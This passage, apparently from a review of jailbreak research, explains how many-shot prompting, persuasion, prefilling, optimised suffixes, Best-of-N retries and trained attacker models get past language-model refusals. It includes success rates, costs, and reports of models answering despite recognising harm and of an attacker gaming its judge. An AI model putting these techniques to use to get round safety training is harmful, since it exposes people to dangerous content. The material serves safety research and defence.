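Examples that resemble one another add less new evidence. This fits the 2024 experiments, in which examples about discrimination alone failed to produce answers to requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Overlap may also explain why the measured curve flattens, since the log-odds would rise in a straight line if every example contributed equally. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers the related interpretation that the examples act like temporary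 fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

Adding more examples does not always make the attack more effective. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, but *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from longer prompts on models of about that size, and suggests that small models retain less of a long prompt. The two papers also measured different things. The power law describes the probability of a particular harmful reply, which can rise steadily while the number of successful attacks hardly changes.

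Anil and colleagues also tried two defences against a prompt containing 205 example dialogues. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 per cent, but a written warning before and after it reduced the rate to 2 per cent. A few sentences of warning outweighed 205 dialogues, so a model does not simply count the examples on each side. They left it to later work to determine how much the warning would impair harmless use.

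### Persuasion

Social cues can also make a model less likely to refuse. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described for influencing people. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on, for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt, and they ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, 126,000 in all. Compliance averaged 35.3 per cent with the control prompts and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones.

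| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has put in more effort for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask | 57% | 76% |
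| Unity | A close relative asks | 23% | 45% |

The effect was in the expected direction for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and it was statistically significant for 19. Effects in single cases can be larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes a request to Claude Haiku 4.5 for which compliance rose from 6 to 66 per cent when a relative asked instead of a stranger.

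Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models, in a pilot, neither always refused nor always helped with, because differences show up most clearly with such substances. The baseline of 35.3 per cent therefore does not represent harmful requests in general.

The control prompts worked between 19 and 57 per cent of the time, although they covered the same models and substances. Their wording therefore made about as much difference as the strongest persuasion did. In the published examples, the control for social proof described the topic as common in university courses, and the control for scarcity was written as a request from a computer program. Cues of legitimacy or format may explain why those two controls worked so often.

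Commitment had the largest effect, but the model may have been continuing a pattern, as with many-shot prompting, rather than acting on anything like a social commitment. In the persuasive version, the conversation already contained an answer to a related request, while the published control had no earlier exchange. Excluding commitment lowers the average gain from 16 to about 12 percentage points.

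In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent across 28,000 conversations. That model was older and did not reason before answering, and some of the requests only asked it to insult the user, so we cannot tell from the smaller gain in 2026 how much newer models have improved.

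Meincke and colleagues offer a plausible but not established explanation: models learn from human text that people defer to experts and favour their relatives, and human raters then reward cooperative replies. The reasoning models sometimes remarked that a user was flattering them. The researchers infer that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, but the experiment cannot show what reasoning changed because every model had it switched on.

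### The first few tokens of a reply

Prefix injection targets the opening of a reply, which matters because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had only been pre-trained.

The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, and the Gemma base model to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. Neither base model had learned to refuse, but both had been trained on enough ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had started. Safety training can therefore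 achieve most of its measured effect just by making such an opening likely.

To see whether this happens in practice, Qi and colleagues measured how far the two versions of each model disagree at each position in a reply. Let *p(v)* be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *v* as the next one, and *q(v)* the probability that the base model gives it, after the same request and the same reply so far. The per-token divergence is

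*D = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))*

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.0. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, it is only 0.005.

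The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests and measured the divergence along those answers. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Chat training also teaches style and format, so refusal may not explain the whole early gap. The low divergence later on means that once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next words much as the base model does.

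An attacker can exploit this directly by writing the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. As the researchers prefilled more of a harmful answer, the chat models continued it more often, from near zero to over 50 per cent of requests. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can prefill its replies, and some companies offered their customers the same option.

Retraining a model gives further evidence, though it is not a jailbreak because it changes the weights. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

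### Why training stops at the opening

Ordinary training gives a model little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to penalise.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. Updates shrink once the model can already predict the right answer, as in the gradient starvation that Liu and colleagues described, but here the training signal is lost because of an easy position in the reply rather than an easy cue in the request. The first word of a refusal may start with a probability of 0.10, while the word after "I cannot" may already have 0.98, which makes its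 update 45 times smaller. Training therefore teaches the model to refuse in the early tokens but barely changes its predictions for later ones.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the start of training. If the model is certain of the next token to within *ε*, weight changes can move its prediction at a rate of at most *c·√(2ε)*, where *c* is a constant. But the probabilities they measured in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B levelled off well short of certainty, and they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. With *ε* at 0.5, the limit is *c*, which implies no reduction. They accept that real models follow a softer form of the assumption, so the proof supports the explanation without establishing it for those models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) made a similar argument earlier, based on gradients, and called the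 pattern inevitable.

Developers can avoid this by changing the training examples. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This increased the divergence further into harmful answers and often made the model more robust against some common attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) later reported less favourable results from tests across nine models. Models trained this way refused substantially more harmless questions from *XSTest* than models using the paper's own method, and the problem depended more strongly on how much text the researchers had prefilled.

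Lyu and colleagues found that even after a long stretch of refusing, a model could continue a short harmful passage inserted into the middle of its refusal. They conclude that a model has to learn to break off harmful text wherever it appears. The attack requires control over the partly written reply, so it mainly threatens models that allow prefilling.

Two papers from late 2026 extended the effect of safety training beyond the opening of the model's output. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes shallow training as still the norm, has the model write an assessment and an explicit decision before it replies. The divergence, or how much training changed the model's predictions, spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports high divergence throughout the model's replies to harmful requests, with little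 change on general ones. However, a model could diverge at every token and still be jailbroken. An explicit decision also gives attackers an obvious new target.

### A direction for refusal

The divergence compares what two models write, but researchers can also look for refusal in the activity inside one model. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages:

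*r = mean activity on harmful prompts − mean activity on harmless prompts*

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two averages. A new prompt with activity (2.5, 4) extends 2.5 units along this direction. Removing the direction leaves (0, 4), so later layers can no longer use the information in the first number.

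Swain and Dutta (2026) report in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this one direction disables refusal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. A detector can find a pattern that the model never uses, but if removing the pattern changes the behaviour, the behaviour depended on it. The result does not show that the whole decision happens in one place, because many separate processes could act through the same direction, and removing it would disable them all.

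The definition is also ambiguous because the harmful prompts in an ordinary test set are mostly the ones that the model refuses, so the difference between the averages can reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. The same kind of overlap in training data leads models to learn spurious correlations. To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as those in *XSTest*.

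Swain and Dutta cite work from 2025 that complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower refusal while the model's activity still encodes harmfulness, so refusal and harmfulness cannot be the same signal. Winninger and colleagues described attacks as moving the activity into "acceptance subspaces", which can extend along more than one direction. When Prakash and colleagues removed features related to refusal one after another, dormant ones became active, which suggests that the model has backups.

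Swain and Dutta also tested how well the refusal direction separates harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.546 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B. A detector that used several measurements for each of 50 features scored 0.788 and 0.719 on the same models. The comparison is uneven because the first method uses one number and the second uses many. A direction can also be necessary for refusal without being a good detector of harm. But the score below 0.5 on Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the view that this direction alone summarises how the model judges a request.

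### Suffixes and attention

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to people, that a search program finds and an attacker adds to the end of a request. The search usually tries to maximise the chance that the model opens its reply by agreeing, which is easier than making a full harmful reply likely. Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough because safety training is shallow, mainly affecting how a reply begins, so a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on and comply.

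A possible mechanism is attention, the process by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. At each position, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request have a combined strength of 6 and everything else has 2, so the request receives 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the attention. If a suffix adds tokens with a combined strength of 16, the request's share falls to 6/24, or 25 per cent. The position that begins the reply then receives much less information about the request.

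According to Swain and Dutta, Hu and colleagues observed in 2025 that attention to the harmful request fell as an attack proceeded. Any added text takes up some attention, so this fall alone does not explain why an attack works. A proper test would compare successful attacks with failed ones and with harmless text of the same length.

The position of a suffix also seems to matter. When Anil and colleagues added an optimised suffix to a harmful request alone, a harmful reply became far more likely. When they added it to every example in a many-shot prompt, the suffix helped less as the prompt grew. They suspect that a suffix works only at particular positions, which would make sense if it redirects attention at the point where the reply begins. By contrast, combining many-shot prompting with an instruction to begin the reply agreeably increased harmful replies at every prompt length they tried.

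### Safety features that a jailbreak holds down

On any given prompt, about 99 per cent of the features that researchers can identify in a model are inactive, and most methods ignore them. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can be inactive either because the prompt contains nothing relevant to it, or because the prompt does but other active features push it below its threshold. They propose that some jailbreaks succeed in the second way. For instance, a request written as a story might activate features for fiction that suppress a feature needed for refusal.

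The researchers studied five small models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen3-8B, using transcoders, which resemble the sparse autoencoders described earlier but break down a layer's computation, not just its activity, into features. To avoid testing millions of features, they selected the 50 in each model that were most consistently more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They scored each of these by multiplying three quantities, all of which must be high for a high score: how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activity, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often switching it off turns refusals into harmful answers.

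Depending on the model, 78 to 100 per cent of these candidate features turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off individually. That threshold is low, but the strongest features changed many more refusals. Switching off one feature in Gemma 3 4B produced harmful answers in 82.5 per cent of the refusals tested. The maximum for any feature in Qwen3-8B was 53.8 per cent, and Swain and Dutta suggest that models with better safety training spread refusal over more features. Narrow features, such as one for requests to disclose confidential information, tended to have larger effects than broad ones, perhaps because no other feature covers the same kind of request.

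The next experiment tested jailbreaks that change only the prompt. An automated attack rewrote refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the model answered. Of the 30 features measured, ten in each of three models, 20 became less active, and suppression from other features rose for 19 of those 20. Among the 10 that became more active, suppression rose for only 2. In Qwen3-8B, the two highest-ranked features lost more than half their activity while the suppression on them more than tripled.

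This comparison probably overstates the loss. Swain and Dutta averaged each feature's activity over all the tokens in a prompt. A rewrite that surrounds the same request with a long story can lower this average even if the feature responds to the request as strongly as before. The increase in suppression does not have this problem, because added neutral text would tend to lower that average too.

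They then left the refused prompts unchanged and strengthened the features that suppress each safety feature.

| Change inside the model | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressing features doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressing features at four times their strength | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressing features at eight times their strength | −42% | 29% |
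| Random features at eight times their strength | −6% | 5% |

Because the prompt stayed the same, this is better evidence that suppression can cause a model to comply. In the real jailbreaks, suppression of the highest-ranked features rose two- to fourfold. Increases of that size changed 9 to 18 per cent of refusals here, whereas every rewritten prompt in the comparison had succeeded. Real attacks may suppress several safety features at once, or may also work in some other way.

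The experiment also doesn't show which effect of the suppressing features leads the model to answer. A feature for fiction influences many parts of the model, and strengthening it could encourage an answer without acting through the safety feature. Swain and Dutta tried the reverse, weakening the suppressing features during a successful jailbreak or restoring the safety feature to its earlier level. Neither change brought the refusal back often. They take this as a sign that refusal depends on several features together, but the result is also consistent with a second route to an answer that bypasses the safety feature.

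In Gemma 3 4B, the feature whose removal disabled the most refusals became 16 per cent more active under attack. A feature can therefore be essential for refusal without being the one a jailbreak suppresses.

Many features and a single refusal direction could both exist if the features all write to that direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the selected features pointed slightly towards refusal, with an average similarity of 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with −0.003 for random features. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring features pointed away from the refusal direction, so if they support refusal, they must do so less directly.

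### Recognising harm without refusing

In chatbots of this kind, the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix or a prefilled opening comes after the request, so it cannot change the activity at the request's tokens or remove any evidence of harm that the model encoded there. It can only change how much of that evidence reaches later tokens, or what the model does with it.

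Prefilling is the clearest case. *Any-Depth Alignment* used a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity at a few special tokens. With it, the model kept refusing almost perfectly after 100 or 1,000 tokens of prefilled text, even after further training. The information needed to refuse was therefore still available long after the model would otherwise have gone along with the text. Optimised suffixes probably belong in the same group, although a model may hardly use what it encoded about the request once its attention has moved elsewhere.

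Instructions that demand an eager opening or forbid refusals act on the form of the reply and don't make the request look less harmful. The model therefore most likely still recognizes the harm, but the experiments in *Jailbroken* examined only replies and could not confirm this. In some past-tense attacks, OpenAI's o1 models also recognized the danger but answered anyway, according to summaries of their reasoning.

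Rewriting the request is different, because the model then processes other words from the start. When an attack turns a request into fiction, safety features become less active, which suggests that the model recognises the harm less strongly, at least in small models. Swain and Dutta also cite a 2024 study in which Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks moved prompts away from the harmful end of a direction for harmfulness. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but both can be right if different attacks work differently, or if the two groups' directions measured partly different things. An unfamiliar form also does not always hide the harm. In the cipher tests described earlier, a detector still recognised almost all the harmful inputs once the model had learned to read them.

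Many-shot examples and persuasion come before or around the request, so they could change how the model interprets it as well as how it replies, but the experiments on them recorded only the replies or their probabilities. Claims about authority or a university course can also make a request look more legitimate. The model may then recognise the dangerous subject but judge the user's purpose differently.

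A detector that reads the model's internal activity is most likely to catch attacks in which the model still recognizes the request as harmful. If rewording the request weakens the internal signal of harm, the detector may miss the request for the same reason the model answers it.

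## How attackers search for inputs that fail

An attacker can jailbreak a model without knowing what happens inside it, as long as they can tell which attempts come closer to working. Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how well each one works, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the search for the next round. The attack on PDF classifiers, which added keywords to malicious files, followed this loop, using the classifier's own score to choose among candidates.

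Attempts are harder to score with a chatbot, because a hopeless one and a near miss can get the same refusal. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker with only yes-or-no feedback can't measure progress, so the search is little better than random guessing. Attack methods differ mainly in what they use to guide the search.

| Method | What guides the search | Main cost | Where it tends to stall |
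|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over tokens | Gradients, which require white-box access | Very many runs of the model for each suffix | Gradients predict the effect of changing a word poorly |
| Random variation | Only whether a reply is harmful | Up to thousands of queries per request | Requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt |
| Language models as attackers | The target's replies and a judge's scores | Running, and often training, the attacking model | No attempt earns a reward, or the judge is easy to fool |
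| Human red-teamers | The target's replies and their own judgement | Skilled people's time | Testing on a large scale is expensive |

### Gradient search over tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches for a suffix that minimises

*L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)*

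The target opening is a phrase in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The researchers didn't use a complete harmful answer as the target, because that would require one specific wording when many would do. A single word of agreement would not be enough, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allow about 2.6 million single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how each swap would change *L* and shortlists the most promising swaps for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample from these shortlists, keeps the swap with the lowest *L*, and repeats the process from there.

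Text is harder to search than images, in large part because gradients give only a rough estimate of what happens when one token replaces another. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, such as those an attacker makes to pixels. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple gradient methods that need little computation break defences for image classifiers far more effectively than people can, but gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable. GCG, one such attack on language models, needs about 256,000 runs of the model to optimise one suffix of 20 tokens.

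GCG was nevertheless a clear advance on AutoPrompt, an older method that considers swaps at only one position per step. Zou and colleagues used each method to optimise a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. On Llama 2 7B, GCG's suffix worked for 84 per cent of the new requests and AutoPrompt's for 35 per cent. Both methods reached 98 per cent on the open chat model Vicuna 7B, so the better search helped only on the more resistant model.

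### From small open models to large closed ones

Attackers cannot compute gradients on a closed model because its weights are private. They can instead optimise a suffix on a small open model and try it on the closed one, which may work because models trained on similar data share some weaknesses. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests.

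| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of four suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The success rates for Google's PaLM 2 are higher than they would be with one reply per prompt, because the researchers sampled eight and counted a success if any was harmful. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5.

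Suffixes that worked better on the small models did not always work better on the large ones. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, although *L* on the small models did not get worse. The suffix had apparently become fitted to peculiarities of the models it was optimised on. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4 to 79.6 per cent but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1 to 24.2 per cent, because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the request.

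These models date from 2023, so the results show that attacks can transfer from small models to large ones, but not how often they do now. Success rates in those tests ranged from 86.6 per cent on GPT-3.5 to 2.1 per cent on Claude 2.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also do without gradients and simply keep trying. If independent attempts each succeed with a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

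*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent*

If a model resists 99.9 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The model would therefore offer little protection against an attacker with a cheap program that can keep trying.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes random changes to the letters of a harmful request, while keeping it readable, until one version gets a harmful reply. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, the attack worked for 89 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, 78 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once without any changes worked for 0.6 per cent of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but also counted answers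 that gave only part of the harmful information.

Running the attack on GPT-4o with up to 100 versions of each request cost only $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. With 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 56 per cent of requests shown as pictures, compared with 87 per cent of text requests.

With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered text succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the same text sent repeatedly, so the changes themselves help the attacker. Luck also plays a part, because when Hughes and colleagues resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful reply only about 20 per cent of the time.

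The share of requests jailbroken, *ASR*, rose with the number of attempts *N* roughly according to a power law:

*−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)*

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded for 41 per cent of requests after 100 attempts and 78 per cent after 10,000. These two points imply that *b* is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the left-hand side. If the pattern continued, 100,000 attempts would jailbreak about 88 per cent of requests. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the rate after several thousand more. Their forecasts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

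This curve rises much more slowly than the calculation with 0.999 suggests because requests differ greatly in difficulty, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For a single request with a chance *p* per attempt, the chance of success after *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which matches their data. The average success rate over many requests rises more slowly than this formula gives for the average *p*. Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 0.01 and half have 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has jailbroken almost all of the first half but only about 10 per cent of the second, or 55 per cent overall. If every request had the average *p* of about 0.005, the figure would be over 99 per cent.

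The average curve follows a power law when a test set has enough very hard requests, in the right proportions. In Hughes and colleagues' data, the attack eventually worked on every request to Llama 3 8B, so none were hard enough for that model, and its curve rose faster than a power law. A developer therefore can't use the average curve to predict how many attempts the attack will need on a particular request.

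Attempts at the same request aren't independent either, if several of them use the same altered version. If one version in ten gets a harmful reply half the time and the others never do, ten replies to a single version give the attacker about a 10 per cent chance of success, because that version is probably one that never works. The chance rises to about 40 per cent if the attacker gets one reply to each of ten versions. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the effects of repeating a version and trying new ones separately, with five parameters for each language model. Fitted to at most 100 versions per request, this statistical model predicted success rates for 10,000 versions.

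Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, *b* grows slowly as attempts accumulate, so a forecast based on a fixed *b* would be too low, as some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were. *Escaping Alignment* tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outsider cannot do with a closed chatbot.

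*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes instead that weak attacks follow a power law, while the success rate of strong attacks approaches 100 per cent exponentially. Biroli thinks the apparent switch between the two patterns could come from the limited size of the test sets. Once an attack has worked on every request except the hardest, the average success rate can only follow that request's exponential curve.

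### Language models as attackers

Best-of-N doesn't use the results of failed attempts, whereas a language model can read a refusal and revise its prompt. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, using an attacking model with no special training. The attacker tried to make a target model break its developer's instructions, which the paper classifies as prompt injection. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time, and the advantage tended to grow with more queries.

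Nasr and colleagues built a search on the same principle. One language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second scores each new attempt from 1 to 10. These scores replace the yes-or-no result and can show partial progress, provided that the second model scores sensibly.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights so that it proposes better attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on harmful goals that were not in its training. Its average success rate rose from 20.87 per cent before training to 37.8 per cent after. But the successful attacks became slightly less varied on average, and adding a reward for variety made some training runs collapse.

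An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make a model write a certain phrase instead of doing its task. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but taught researchers nothing useful about the defence. Researchers therefore have to read the successful attacks and not rely on the score alone.

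### A curriculum of weakened models

Reinforcement learning has a more basic problem when the target refuses almost everything, because a group of attempts that all fail teaches the attacker nothing. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, address this by starting with an easier target. They train a copy of the target to stop refusing and record how its weights changed. They then create a series of targets with weights

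*W = W₀ + α·ΔW*

Here *W₀* is the original model and *ΔW* is the change that removes refusals. When *α* is 1, the target rarely refuses. Once the attacker's average score is high enough, the program lowers *α* by a step and training continues against a slightly stricter target. This repeats until *α* is 0 and the target is the original model.

The attacker was a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were two larger open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The attacker tried to obtain instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The researchers compared the curriculum with two other methods. One trained the attacker directly against the original target. The other, an existing method called the propensity bound, samples replies from a weakened target and adjusts the reward according to how likely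 the original would have been to give them.

In one experiment, researchers chose four tasks per target on which thousands of attempts by an untrained attacker had all failed, then trained a separate attacker for each task. In another, they trained one attacker on eight tasks and tested it on 39 new ones. The success rate is the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. An attempt succeeded only if a strict judge model found that the reply met all of its criteria.

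| Target and experiment | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, separate attackers | 0% | 0–10% | under 1% to 50% |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning, separate attackers | 0% | 0% | under 1% to 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b, separate attackers | 0–16% | about 0% | 26–61% |
| Gemma 4, one attacker on 39 new tasks | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one attacker on 39 new tasks | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

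The curriculum did best on all twelve combinations of target and single task, but some of its training runs against Gemma 4 produced no successes at all. In a separate test where the steps between targets were too large, all three runs reached the original model and then failed against it.

With several tasks, the propensity bound outperformed the curriculum on both targets. Even direct training did slightly better than the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because the easier tasks already helped the attacker learn the harder ones. The curriculum therefore seems most useful when an attacker has one difficult goal and no easier version to practise on.

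The propensity bound's poor results on single tasks are partly unexplained. In many of those runs, the attacking model refused to write jailbreaks, even at the end of training. Burzyński and colleagues removed these refusals for one task on which the curriculum had always worked, but only one of three new runs succeeded.

The success rates also depend on the judge, which was gpt-oss-120b even when that model was the target. Other judges agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts roughly 78 to 90 per cent of the time and tended to give gpt-oss-120b's replies lower scores. No human experts checked whether the instructions would work.

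A training run cost about $50 for a single task and $200 for several, so most attackers could afford one. But they would need the target's weights to make the weakened copies. The study did not train against any closed model.

Many of the successful prompts gave the target an expert role and presented the request as teaching or academic research. In one run the researchers followed closely, the attacker moved from openly hostile scenarios towards this academic style as the targets became stricter. By trial and error, it had found signs of legitimacy that human attackers also use.

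### People and automated attackers

People long had the advantage over automated attacks on language models because they can reason about why a prompt failed and switch to a completely different approach. A search that replaces one token at a time cannot do this. In 2023, the automated suffixes that Zou and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 failed for some requests. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

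Nasr and colleagues measured this advantage in 2025 with a prompt-injection competition that had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. A large crowd can try many more ideas than one person, so a typical participant might not have beaten the program. In one challenge without a defence, only 1.9 to 11.1 per cent of submissions worked, depending on the model.

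By contrast, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that automatic attacks succeeded more often than any manual technique in another competition that year. The best manual technique worked in 17.2 per cent of conversations. However, participants chose their own methods, so the tasks on which they used automatic and manual attacks may not have been equally difficult.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is stronger evidence that the lead has narrowed. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack a varied group of models that were also being trained to resist. In earlier trials against a single model, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Against several, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

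In one test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's extra training, attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 competition where people had written prompt injections. With only one attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people had. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten further tasks that involved stealing data, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

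Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate. The test could not measure this, because the competition had already supplied the scenarios and goals. The test also covered prompt injection but not jailbreaks, so people may still be better at jailbreaking, even though GPT-Red's training included it.

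GPT-Red also took far more computing power to train than the other automated attackers. It used roughly as much as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model, so most people outside the largest AI companies could not train a similar attacker.

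## Training models to resist attack

The models that OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red underwent a form of adversarial training, or training on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal for image classifiers as a formula:

*minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]*

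Here *θ* is the network's weights, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance up to 8/255 in each pixel value. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and the minimum outside means that the developer looks for weights that keep this loss low.

If the worst loss is close to zero for every image, no allowed change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside *S*, and in practice nobody can calculate the exact worst loss for a large network.

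### One round of training

Developers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.

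Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the attack may change it by up to 8 in either direction. The attack starts at a random value in that range, say 103. If the gradient shows that a higher value increases the loss, the next two steps raise it to 105 and then 107. Another step would reach 109, which is over the limit, so the procedure sets the value to 108. It treats every value in every image of the batch the same way. The developers then adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and compute the attacks on the next batch using the updated network. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss that also rewards good performance on the unaltered images, and estimate that the ten steps make a round of training take nine times as much computation.

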